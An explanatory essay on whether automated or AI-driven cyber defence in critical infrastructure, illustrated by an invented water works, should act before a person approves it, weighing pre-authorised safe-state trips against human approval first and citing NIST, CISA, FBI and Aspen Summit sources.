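# Human-on-the-loop oversight of machine-speed cyber defence in critical infrastructure

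## Control systems, safe states and the three kinds of human oversight

In human-on-the-loop oversight, a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. In the cyber defence of critical infrastructure such as power, water and fuel, this means software may respond to an attack before anyone has approved the response. The software might cut a network link or move an industrial process into a condition that engineers chose in advance because it should not harm people or equipment. People then run the recovery.

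Opinions differ on whether operators should let software respond to attacks on its own. Some would authorise the response in advance, since an attack may unfold before anyone can phone the plant manager. Others want a person to approve it first, since a wrong shutdown can cut off water or power. A middle position lets software take only some actions without approval. Much of the disagreement comes from the differences between a plant and an office, starting with the equipment.

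### From the sensor to the office network

Operational technology, or OT, is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Information technology, or IT, includes the more familiar systems for email, billing and files. The US standards institute, NIST, counts building controls and door-access systems as OT, along with the control systems of factories and utilities, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

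The example here is an invented water works that supplies 100,000 customers. All its figures are illustrative. A pump doses the water with chlorine to disinfect it. One controller runs the dosing pump, another runs the valves, and a single supervisory server collects data from both controllers. A remote-access gateway lets the equipment vendor's engineers log in from outside to do maintenance. Tanks beyond the treatment plant hold 12 hours' worth of treated water.

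Any such system is built on a control loop. A sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target, the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator, in this case the dosing pump, carries out the correction. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer for harsh surroundings. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Kumar and Vardhan, 2025) describes a repeating cycle in which the PLC reads the inputs, runs its program on them and writes the outputs. Each cycle typically takes milliseconds.

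Automatic controllers adjust a plant's physical processes all day without a person approving each correction. NIST points out that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. The narrower dispute in cyber defence is whether suspicion of an intruder should be able to trigger such an automatic action.

A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system oversees the controllers. Its server polls them at set intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), stores the readings, raises alarms and sends down new set points. Operators see all this on a screen, the human-machine interface. With a 60-second poll, the readings they see can be a minute old. The controllers run their own programs, so a process can often carry on when the server is unreachable. SCADA suits equipment scattered over a wide area, and Kumar and Vardhan name water supply among its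 main users. A refinery on a single site is more likely to have a distributed control system, in which the controllers exchange data directly with one another.

Engineers commonly draw this arrangement as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The level descriptions in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries.

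| Level | What it contains | At the invented water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, outlet valve |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The two controllers |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | The supervisory server and its screen |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management, archives of past readings | Past readings, which the same server stores |
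| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Billing, email, customer records |

The levels matter for security because an intruder often starts near the top, where the email is, and works down towards the machinery. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the office and the plant, with no direct traffic across it. In practice the separation has weakened, because plants that once ran proprietary protocols on special hardware with few outside connections now use ordinary network equipment and allow remote maintenance. The vendor's gateway at the water works is one such remote connection, and it gives access close to the controllers without passing through the office. In this field, isolation means cutting network links to or within a plant so that an intruder cannot reach further equipment.

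### Why a plant cannot respond like an office

Security staff in an office worry first about who can read data and whether it is accurate. If a laptop looks infected, they can take it off the network and rebuild it, and its user loses a morning. In a plant, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and it states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Many processes run continuously, so rebooting a component may be unacceptable, and operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead.

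Confidentiality ranks lower because losing it doesn't affect the water itself. The theft of the customer list would be a serious problem for the water works, but a wrong chlorine dose or a loss of supply would affect 100,000 households and businesses.

Utilities also depend on one another. NIST describes a scenario in which a power grid loses the microwave network that carries its control signals. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into blackouts that affect water treatment and fuel pipelines. Isolation deliberately cuts communication links too, so a defender who cuts one needs to know what relied on it.

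Old equipment also makes the defender's work harder. NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years, while OT components often last 10 to 15. Many OT components have no spare memory or processing power for security tools, and some cannot encrypt their traffic or log errors. Intrusion detection software may therefore have less evidence to work with in a plant than in an office, even though acting on a mistake does more harm in a plant.

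Safety and availability are usually compatible, since a plant that runs normally provides both. During an attack they can conflict, because stopping the process may protect people and machinery but deprive customers of the service.

### Safe states: a fixed destination and an uncertain trigger

A safe state is a predefined condition of a process in which it should not harm people or equipment, such as pumps stopped and valves shut. A trip is an automatic move into the safe state when specified circumstances arise.

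The best-known device for this purpose is the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to trip a process at a physical limit. NIST associates it mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. For example, if the system's own sensors read a pressure above the maximum engineers have set for a vessel, its logic shuts off the feed, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. Much of its value comes from this separation, because a fault in the ordinary controls leaves the protection working. Engineers used to keep the two physically separate, with no network connection. Some newer designs let them communicate, which gives operators more information, but the makers must still meet the same international standard for safety instrumented systems, IEC 61511.

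A safety instrumented system reacts only to physical readings. High pressure will trip it whether the cause is a stuck valve, a tired operator or an intruder, but the system does not respond to an intruder who has so far only looked around. Automatic cyber defence is meant to act on signs of intrusion before any reading crosses a limit.

For the invented water works the safe state has five parts:

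- The dosing pump stops.
- The outlet valve between the treatment plant and the tanks shuts, so that no wrongly dosed water gets through.
- The remote links go down, including the vendor's gateway.
- Both controllers switch to local mode, in which they accept commands only from a panel on the site.
- Customers draw on the stored water, which lasts 12 hours in this example. By then somebody must have restarted treatment or found another supply.

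Anyone who proposes to reach this state automatically is really proposing two things, and the arguments for one do not carry over to the other. One is the destination. It can be deterministic, meaning that fixed logic produces the same result every time, with no learned model choosing anything at the moment of action. Engineers can write the sequence down, test each valve, and rehearse the whole thing on a quiet Sunday. (A sequence that always ends in the same place may still end in a bad place, which is a matter of what stopping costs.)

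The trigger for the sequence is different because it depends on a probabilistic judgement that an attack is under way. The evidence might be a login from an unfamiliar address followed by a change to the chlorine set point. An intruder could produce that pattern, but so could the vendor's engineer working late from a hotel. A pressure sensor can also fail, but it directly measures the quantity being limited, whereas a login is only a clue to someone's intentions.

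A trigger written as a fixed rule can still be wrong. A rule such as "trip if a remote user changes the dose at night" gives the same answer every time, so it can be wrong every time the vendor works at night. How far to trust an alarm also depends on how rare real attacks are, so CISA advises operators to compare the number of false positives they expect from an AI system with the base rate of true positives. A defence that a supplier calls deterministic may therefore move to a predictable safe state but still have a trigger whose error rate is unknown.

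### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary of human oversight comes largely from a debate about weapons. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), an early official use, predicts that people will move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they will monitor the execution of certain decisions. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reports that they would keep the authority and ability to override the system.

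Three years later, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and divided robotic weapons into three classes. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both on their own, under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input.

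The terms carry over to a plant without much strain. Imagine that monitoring software at the water works flags a suspicious change to the chlorine dose:

- Human-in-the-loop: the software proposes the safe state on the operator's screen and waits. Nothing moves until a person approves.
- Human-on-the-loop: the software stops the pump and shuts the valve by itself, and alerts the operator, who can halt the sequence or reverse it.
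- Human-out-of-the-loop: the software does the same, and nobody is in a position to intervene.

The official literature uses other names for the same ideas. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched "in the loop" to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" to its "human-supervised autonomous". The Pentagon's term "autonomous", used alone, covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, which invites confusion. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. NIST also uses "human in the loop" for systems where sensors only report to a monitoring station and a person works out what to do, with no machine proposing anything.

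The U.S. Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that operators of an operator-supervised weapon be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This condition is worth applying to plants, where the deadline is the end of the override window, the time within which a qualified person can still usefully stop or reverse an automatic action. If the window is two minutes and the only qualified person is a 40-minute drive away, the plant has human-on-the-loop oversight only in its documentation.

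Human Rights Watch made the same point about weapons, and classed a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Its report quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer on the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The operator has half a second to veto, and few are willing to overrule the machine. Israel's Iron Dome interceptor formally puts a human in the loop because an operator must give the command to fire, but that operator must also decide almost at once, and under enough time pressure an approval is hard to distinguish from a veto.

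The weapons analogy has limits. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not govern network defence, let alone a civilian water works. Its nearest parallel is an exemption from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against time-critical attacks and fire at objects, not people. Supporters of automatic cyber defence can fairly point out that it is also defensive, faces fast threats and has a narrow role. But a false alarm that shuts down a water works stops water treatment, whereas one that fires an interceptor mostly wastes ammunition, although falling fragments can hurt people. Overriding a shutdown can also take longer and need more care than stopping a gun, because the operator has to restart the plant.

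### Automated and autonomous defence

How much a person oversees a system is separate from how the system selects its actions, but writers often use "autonomous" to describe both.

Human Rights Watch quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls a machine automatic if it carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm that paints cars. An autonomous machine also follows a program, but it works in an open environment and adjusts its behaviour to its sensor readings. By this definition, a safety instrumented system is automatic, and so is a script that shuts the outlet valve whenever a particular alarm sounds.

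Research on cyber defence classifies human oversight differently. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of system. Automated systems follow fixed rules and need a human to start them, autonomic systems adapt and manage themselves under limited human oversight, and autonomous systems operate without human intervention. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to AI security tools written partly at the robot-security firm Alias Robotics, describes a scale from automation, where a human controls execution, through a partnership in which the AI suggests options and a human makes the final decision, to "agency", where the AI operates independently and humans only oversee it.

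Both schemes tie how a system chooses its actions to how closely humans supervise it, which is awkward in a plant. A safety trip follows fixed rules but needs no human to start it, so it falls outside Huang and colleagues' definition of "automated". A language-model agent may study an intrusion and draft its own containment plan, yet still need human approval to act. It is clearer to separate method from supervision. Automated defence carries out actions that people specified beforehand, under conditions they also specified, while autonomous defence selects or composes its action at the time. Either can have a human in, on or out of the loop.

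CISA's guidance draws a similar distinction. The agencies class the traditional control logic of plants, and some safety instrumented systems, as automation without machine learning, and direct most of their caution at machine learning, language models and AI agents. They advise limiting active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop. An operator can follow this advice and still have a fixed shutdown sequence that runs automatically. The advice is less clear on whether a learned model may trigger that sequence, because the model would then control the plant only by deciding when to stop it.

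### Who approves a response

In many organisations, alerts go first to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the company's networks. Its members work from playbooks, which set out what to do about a given kind of incident. Huang and colleagues describe the versions built into today's response software as procedural checklists of steps and actions. A playbook for the water works might start with confirming the change of dose with the control room, then calling the vendor and closing the vendor's gateway. Some steps may run automatically, while others need a named person's approval.

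Who approves a step depends on what it affects. Titles vary, but a common pattern is roughly as follows. The security lead can approve measures on the office network, such as locking an account. Anything that affects the process goes to the plant manager, or at night to the shift supervisor, who knows what closing a valve will do to the pressure in the mains. In a large incident, the company appoints an incident commander to direct the technical, operational and public sides of the response together. Executives decide on steps with consequences for the whole business, such as interrupting supply to a city. At a small utility, one person may hold two or three of these roles and may be asleep when a decision is needed.

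Each person in the chain has knowledge that the others lack. The security lead can judge whether the login looks hostile but may not know how long the tanks will last, while the plant manager knows the tanks but may not be able to judge the login. NIST wants control engineers, control system operators and IT security professionals to work closely together for much the same reason. It also makes the chief information or security officer, together with the chief executive or chief operating officer, completely accountable for the security of the OT system and for any safety incident or equipment damage that a cyber incident causes. CISA asks operators to settle roles before they bring AI into a plant, partly to avoid confusion over liability after something goes wrong.

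An attack may move too fast for people to work through the chain. With a pre-authorised response, the same people approve a specific defensive action before any incident, along with the conditions under which software may take it. They also write down its operating envelope, which sets out the assets, times and actions that automatic defence may cover. At the water works, they might agree in March that software may close the vendor's gateway at any hour, but may stop the dosing pump only when the tanks are at least half full. If an attack came at three in the morning in October, the software could close the gateway without anyone having to reach the plant manager first.

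## The case for pre-authorised automatic response

Supporters of pre-authorised response still want people to approve defensive actions, but before an attack rather than during it. When software at the invented water works closes the vendor's gateway one night in October, it is carrying out a decision that the plant manager made in March. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, recommends that they sort responses before any warning arrives into those that software carries out by itself, those that staff may take at once, and those reserved for whoever is in charge of the service. The FBI writes that people remain responsible for each of these choices and "make them in advance."

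The argument has four premises:

1. Some attacks do harm before the people who would have to approve a response can confer.
2. People choose a response better in calm than in a crisis.
3. If the response ends in a known safe state, a wrong decision to act does limited damage.
4. During an attack, people are most useful for working out what happened and restarting the plant.

If all four hold, the people in charge should choose the response beforehand, let software carry it out, and save their own time for recovery.

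### Who argues for it

Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, summed up the case at the Aspen Cyber Summit in Washington in November 2026: "At machine speed, the only defense is a machine speed defense." The quotation comes from *The 2026 Aspen Cyber Summit at Plaintext Speed* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a security blogger's digest of the session transcripts. Drew Bagley of the security company CrowdStrike said at the same summit that the fastest intruder his company saw last year needed 27 seconds to get beyond the first machine, a figure hrbrmstr calls cherry-picked.

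Both speakers have a commercial interest. Aspen Digital's *2026 Agenda* lists Neuberger as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, and Bagley as CrowdStrike's chief privacy and policy officer. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and contains intrusions, and it paid for the summit's reception. Craig Opie, co-founder of the vendor Holocron Security, argues in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026) that responses that depend on human decisions are too slow to match automated attacks. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* urges Congress and the administration to enable AI-enabled defences in OT. The coalition is an industry group that security vendors founded. Its report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, some of them from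 critical infrastructure sectors, but none of the named advocates runs a plant.

The US government is funding research on automated cyber response. In December 2025 NIST committed $20 million to two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The nonprofit research organisation MITRE operates both, and MITRE (2025) lists "automating responses" among the aims of the infrastructure centre. An August 2026 announcement from NIST describes that centre's work as a two-year sprint to develop AI agents for "ultra-high-speed cyberthreat detection and remediation", with water treatment among the services to protect. NIST did not specify who would approve the agents' actions, or whether the agents would drive a process to a safe state. The announcement uses the phrase "human in the loop" about the manufacturing centre's robots.

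The four premises give much stronger support to a fixed shutdown that engineers have rehearsed than to an AI agent that devises its own response. If software devises the response during the attack, nobody has chosen it calmly in advance or can be sure how far its effects will extend.

The FBI accepts only part of the case. It wants organisations to identify containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials or isolating affected systems, that can run automatically under predefined conditions. But if a step might cut off an essential service, it would leave the decision to whoever is in charge of that service, who should write down beforehand when they would take it offline.

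### How well the premises hold up

Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly dosed water at the water works takes 20 minutes to travel from the dosing pump to the outlet valve, and that someone needs 30 minutes to reach the shift supervisor and explain the problem. Approval then arrives ten minutes after the bad water started flowing into the tanks. If the supervisor is in the control room and needs only five minutes, automatic response has much less benefit. Whether human approval is too slow therefore depends on the plant and the time of day as well as on the attacker. Bagley's figure of 27 seconds can't settle this, because it measures how quickly an intruder reaches a second computer, and an intruder who has done so may still be far from controlling a pump.

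Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, dislikes the slogan "machine speed", but his *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) also supports the premise. He points out that self-spreading attacks are decades old and denies that only AI can stop them. In his account, much of the damage happens after the alarm has worked, because the ransomware keeps running while the security team declares a critical incident and deliberates with other departments. Getting from the first alert to a completed clean-up can take days. Deciding on the response beforehand helps with this delay in a way that a faster alarm doesn't. Hutchins's own priority is to harden the network so that fewer intrusions need an emergency response at all, but this is harder in a plant. According to a panel's estimate reported by hrbrmstr, operators in some OT environments apply only 10 to 20 per cent of patches.

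Deciding on automatic responses in advance gives staff time to work out what a shutdown would affect. The plant manager, the security lead and the vendor can go through the drawings together and find out that closing the gateway also cuts off a remote chlorine reading. They may not be able to do that during an attack at three in the morning. The FBI suggests preparing a simple dependency map that shows which systems and suppliers a shutdown would affect. However, a decision made months earlier is based on typical conditions. It can't take account of a tank that is out of service for cleaning, or a large fire that is drawing down the mains, unless someone thought to include those conditions. The FBI also wants every automatic protection to have a review time, which helps with gradual changes at the plant but not with a fire that started an hour ago.

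Much of the argument rests on the safe state, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *C* be the cost of a trip and *L* the harm that the trip would prevent if the attack is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, tripping is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a contaminated supply would do 20 times as much harm as a night's lost treatment (again an illustrative ratio), software should trip on any alarm with more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. Supporters can therefore admit that their alarms are often wrong and still want software to act on them. The calculation goes badly wrong if nobody can put an upper limit on *C*. The FBI warns that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial systems, and the Aspen agenda's description of its OT session refers to "systems we cannot afford to shut down". The calculation also leaves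 out the option of waiting. Ten minutes of checking might move *p* from 5 per cent to nearly zero or nearly one, so an immediate trip is better only where the plant can't wait that long.

The last premise is that people are still needed to investigate and to restart the plant. Software can shut a valve faster than anyone, but it can't ring the vendor's engineer and ask whether he changed the dose. Someone also has to judge whether the equipment is trustworthy enough to restart. The premise holds only if such people exist and have practised. Speakers at the Aspen session on OT thought tabletop exercises inadequate and wanted teams to practise rebuilding systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by the training organisation SANS in which only 15 per cent of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours.

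### One response at the water works, step by step

The table shows a single incident at the invented water works. All times and readings are illustrative, and the tanks are full when the incident begins.

| Step | What happens | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 03:12:00 | Monitoring software flags a login through the vendor's gateway from an unfamiliar address, then a command to triple the chlorine dose | Inference: the software judges that the pattern looks hostile |
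| Condition check, 03:12:01 | The response software confirms that nobody has booked maintenance, that the new dose is outside the approved range and that the tanks are at least half full | Fixed logic |
| Isolation, 03:12:02 | The vendor's gateway closes and the other remote links go down | Fixed logic |
| Trip, 03:12:05 | The dosing pump stops, the outlet valve shuts and both controllers switch to local mode | Fixed logic |
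| Hold, from 03:13 | The plant stays stopped while customers draw on 12 hours of stored water | Fixed logic: nothing restarts by itself |
| Notification, 03:13 | The system calls the shift supervisor, the plant manager and the security lead, and sends them a record of what it did | Fixed logic |
| Human verification, to about 06:00 | Staff ring the vendor, test the water with a hand-held kit and compare the controllers' programs with stored copies | Inference, by people |
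| Restart, from about 06:00 | Staff bring treatment back under local control, test the first water and open the outlet valve | Human judgement, with a written checklist |

Everything between the alarm and the human verification is deterministic, and engineers can test it like any other shutdown. But the sequence starts with an inference, and the condition check only partly makes up for that. The check can confirm that no maintenance is booked, but engineers sometimes forget to book the work they are doing. The check also relies on a tank level reading, and if that comes from the supervisory server, an intruder there may have altered it. A careful design would read the level from a separate sensor and send the trip along its own wiring.

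The conditions also determine when the software must do less. If the tanks had been under half full, the March agreement would have allowed the software to close the gateway but left any decision about the pump to a person.

It is often better to close the gateway and keep treatment running. The Aspen session on energy used "operating through compromise" to mean assuming that some intrusions will succeed, isolating the critical OT and keeping the power on. In *CI Fortify*, Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring, describes similar joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on isolating vital systems under attack. Isolation isn't enough in this incident, because the command to triple the dose has already reached the controller and the pump will keep overdosing the water after the intruder is shut out.

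Local mode stops an intruder on the supervisory server from undoing the trip, but it also stops the on-call operator from undoing it from home, so somebody has to drive in. The FBI asks for an approved test as evidence that an automatic protection works. In the test, the protection takes effect and notifies someone, and the person named to reverse it then does so. At the water works, the test would have to include that person's drive to the site.

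Operators have chosen to stop and switch to manual operation without software doing it for them. In late 2023, Iranian state-sponsored hackers locked staff at several US water facilities out of their controllers, and the World Economic Forum (2026) reports that the authorities immediately took systems offline and ran them by hand. The Forum uses the incident to argue for matching attackers' speed with AI, but it is better evidence that a fallback existed, since people made the decision and its account gives no sign that they made it too late.

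### Trips that nobody approves at the time

Power grids, reactors and railways have relied for decades on machines that act first and inform people afterwards.

| Automatic trip | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Current or voltage on a power line that indicates a fault | Opens a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second |
| Automatic load shedding | Grid frequency below a set value | Disconnects blocks of customers |
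| Reactor shutdown | Neutron levels, pressure or temperature beyond a limit | Inserts the control rods within seconds |
| Automatic train braking | Speed too high for the train to stop in time, or a train passing a stop signal | Applies the brakes |

Load shedding is the closest match to the water works, because it deliberately takes a service away from people who have done nothing wrong. When a grid has too little generation for its load, the frequency falls, and if it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage. Relays prevent this by cutting off some customers. On 9 August 2019 the frequency in Great Britain dropped to 48.8 hertz, against a normal 50, and relays disconnected more than a million customers. They did so without approval from a control room, at a frequency and in an order that engineers had set long before. Staff spent their time restoring power, which took less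 than an hour.

This is a good precedent for three of the premises: the harm comes too fast for people to confer, people made the choice calmly in advance, and they handled the restart. It also shows that cutting off an essential service without a person's approval at the time can be acceptable in principle, since grid operators already do it.

The relay is a much weaker precedent for how an automatic cyber response is triggered. It directly measures low frequency, which is itself the dangerous condition, whereas the cyber response acts on a guess about a person the software can't observe directly.

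A research system from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm shows how long that chain of guesses can be. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers built a replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks, and attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time. They used the traffic to train a software agent that decides by itself when to intervene. In each interval, the agent receives six counts of data packets moving around the network and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It then does nothing, resets a supervisory computer, resets one of the tank processes, or resets all the supervisory and control machines together. A reset can briefly interrupt the process.

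The best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network. It kept 500 running guesses about that state and updated them using a model that included how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would not have. The data were also limited. The team collected 40,000 half-minute samples, but modelling how traffic varies with the full state of the network would have taken roughly 100 million, so they modelled only how it varies with the attacker's actions. The study did not cover other network layouts or other kinds of attack and left operational safety to future work, whereas an engineer who sets a frequency relay has no comparable gaps to fill.

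Redundancy also works differently in cyber defence. A reactor typically has several independent sensors for each quantity and trips when, say, two out of four agree, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Three security alerts about the same odd login are not independent, because all three are wrong if the login is the vendor's engineer working from a hotel. An intruder, unlike a short circuit, can also study the trigger and adapt to it.

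Still, measuring and inferring differ only in degree. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected Sammis-Star, a major transmission line that had no fault on it. The line was carrying a heavy load at low voltage, which the relay measured correctly but misidentified as a distant short circuit. The loss of the line set off the cascade that blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Engineers could later work out exactly which readings had caused the error and change the settings, which is harder to do when a model misclassifies a login.

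### Tying the trigger to something checkable

Supporters reply that a cyber trip can depend on a physical limit, or on a simple condition that anyone could verify from the records, instead of on software's judgement about whether there is an intruder.

With a physical limit, the water works would trip when the measured chlorine leaves a safe range, whatever the cause. This makes the cyber trip comparable to a relay, but also nearly redundant, because an ordinary safety trip on chlorine would do the same job without security software. The cyber trip was meant to act before the chlorine left that range.

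A rule about commands acts earlier. The plant could trip on any remote command that sets the dose outside the approved range or arrives when no maintenance is booked. Because the rule doesn't depend on who sent the command or why, it would stop a careless vendor as well as an intruder, which the plant's operators would probably want. If a command is outside the range, the controller could respond even more mildly by refusing it and keeping the old dose. Many incidents that seem to call for an automatic shutdown may only need a controller that rejects out-of-range commands.

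The operator can also require two conditions to be met before the automatic response triggers, such as a suspicious login and a forbidden command. This reduces unnecessary responses but misses any attack that meets only one condition.

All of these triggers miss attacks that stay within the rules. An intruder might keep the dose inside its approved range but low enough to weaken the disinfection over several weeks. An intruder who can falsify the chlorine reading can defeat a limit that depends on it. A dose limit would also have missed the 2023 lockouts if the water stayed normal while staff lost control of the equipment. An intruder who has got in and learned the layout but has not yet sent any commands breaks no rule about commands. At this stage, closing the gateway would do the most good and stopping the pump the least.

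## The case for human approval first

People who want human approval first would have a person approve any defensive action that could change a physical process or what the operators can see and control. This would cover closing a gateway as well as stopping a pump, because closing a gateway can also affect the process, for instance by cutting off a remote chlorine reading when the operators need it. Software could still watch the network, collect evidence and show the supervisor a proposed response. It could also lock a billing clerk's email account without asking, because the physical process doesn't depend on it.

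A mistaken shutdown does harm immediately, whereas an intruder may not have done any yet. A person who takes a few minutes to check can often find out whether the alarm is real, and can then choose a milder response than a shutdown.

### What the control room knows

Many responses that are routine in an office can blind or halt a plant. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Response | In an office | At the invented water works |
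|---|---|---|
| Cut a suspect machine off the network | One person can't work | If the machine is the supervisory server, operators lose their readings and alarms while the pump keeps dosing |
| Lock a suspect account | Its owner rings the help desk | Operators who share the account all lose the controls |
| Block unusual traffic | A web page fails to load | A rare but legitimate command, such as a switch to the standby pump, never arrives |
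| Restart the machine | Someone loses unsaved work | A controller stops dosing until it is running again |

Dean Parsons makes the engineers' argument in *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, written for the training organisation SANS. He warns that taking an operator's screen, a controller or a protective relay offline at the wrong time may reduce the cyber risk but create a physical one. He counts automated shutdowns among the office IT practices that can damage equipment or make a plant unsafe, and says a company that adopts them in a plant risks a "self-inflicted control system outage".

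Whether an action is safe often depends on facts that don't appear in network traffic. The shift supervisor may know that the outlet valve has been sticking all week, that a contractor is working inside one of the tanks, or that a colleague ordered the odd-looking change of dose ten minutes ago. Knowing who ordered a change matters more as intruders rely less on malicious software. Parsons describes attackers who use stolen logins and the plant's own engineering tools, so security software detects nothing overtly wrong. An automatic trigger then has little evidence to act on. A person may do no better from the same screen alone, but can also ask colleagues whether they ordered the change.

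Parsons argues that staff can contain an intruder without shutting down the plant. If they understand the threat, have confined it and can see that it isn't affecting the process, it may be safer to keep running. He wants engineers to lead that decision, which depends on the state of the plant at that moment.

His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites a 2025 SANS survey in which more than one in five organisations had suffered an incident in their industrial systems in the past year, and he reports that organisations that involve engineers in planning say they recover faster. Neither finding compares automatic responses with human-approved ones. Well-run companies probably both involve engineers and recover faster, and SANS sells the training he recommends.

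### What a few minutes of checking are worth

The earlier rule for when to trip, *p* > *C* / *L*, left out the option of checking first. To include it, suppose a check always gives the right answer, and that a fraction *d* of the harm *L* happens while it is going on. An immediate trip costs *C* whether or not the attack is real. Checking first costs nothing if the alarm is false, and *C* + *d* × *L* if it is real. Checking is therefore cheaper on average when

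*p* × (*C* + *d* × *L*) < *C*, or equivalently *d* < ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C* / *L*).

The table keeps the illustrative assumption that contaminated water would do 20 times as much harm as a night's lost treatment.

| Chance that the alarm is right | Check first if the delay lets through less than |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent of the harm |
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent of the harm |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent of the harm |
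| 80 per cent | about 1 per cent of the harm |

The less reliable an alarm is, the stronger the case for having a person check it before software acts. Under the earlier rule, a 5 per cent chance that an alarm was right was just enough to justify an automatic trip. If a person can check the alarm first, that chance justifies an automatic trip only if nearly all the harm would happen before the check ended. Real checks are less reliable than this comparison assumes, since a tired supervisor may approve whatever the screen proposes, and such errors weaken the case for waiting.

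### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

The most authoritative support for human approval is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their best-known advice, one item in a list about fitting AI into existing plants, is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop".

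Of the two reasons given, safety and latency, only safety supports human approval. An AI system may respond too slowly for the strict timing of a control process, and waiting for a person to approve each action would make it slower still. Latency is therefore a reason to keep AI out of the control loop altogether.

In discussing oversight, the agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them." Speed is therefore also a reason for caution, since software that can stop an attack in seconds can also make a mistake in seconds. Where AI is changing the control logic itself, the agencies want points at which a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant could mark such a point. They also say that operators should "almost certainly" not use large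 language models to make safety decisions.

This advice rests on the principle that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety means the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. The principle doesn't settle who would be legally liable for a wrong decision. Nor does it by itself require approval at the time, since the manager who authorised a trip in March also took responsibility. The agencies' practical reasons for keeping operators involved bear more directly on timing. Operators supply context and catch errors, and taking part keeps them in training for emergencies. The training benefit, if real, applies even when the operator merely confirms what the software proposed.

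The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine, worded the advice more broadly in its press release (NSA, 2025). It asked operators to bring a human into "critical decisions", which would cover shutting down a plant even if AI did not directly control the equipment.

The agencies state that any action under the document is voluntary. They had help from industry, including BP and the security vendors Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, so their caution is hard to attribute to ignorance of the products.

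### Does an AI alarm that starts a fixed trip count?

The agencies' caution is mostly about learned models and AI agents rather than fixed logic. They accept that operators may also apply the guidance to logic-based automation, but they don't emphasize this, and they want the process to revert to traditional automation or manual control if an AI system fails. An ordinary safety trip is therefore well outside their warning.

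The agencies' list of AI uses is more permissive than the warning suggests. At the level of the local controllers, it includes small pre-trained models that help with "maintaining a known safe state". In describing the enterprise levels, where the office systems are, the agencies mention "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems", but the AI uses they list there are analytical, such as detecting threats and informing decisions about resilience. They don't say whether a defence that runs in the office network may stop a pump in the plant.

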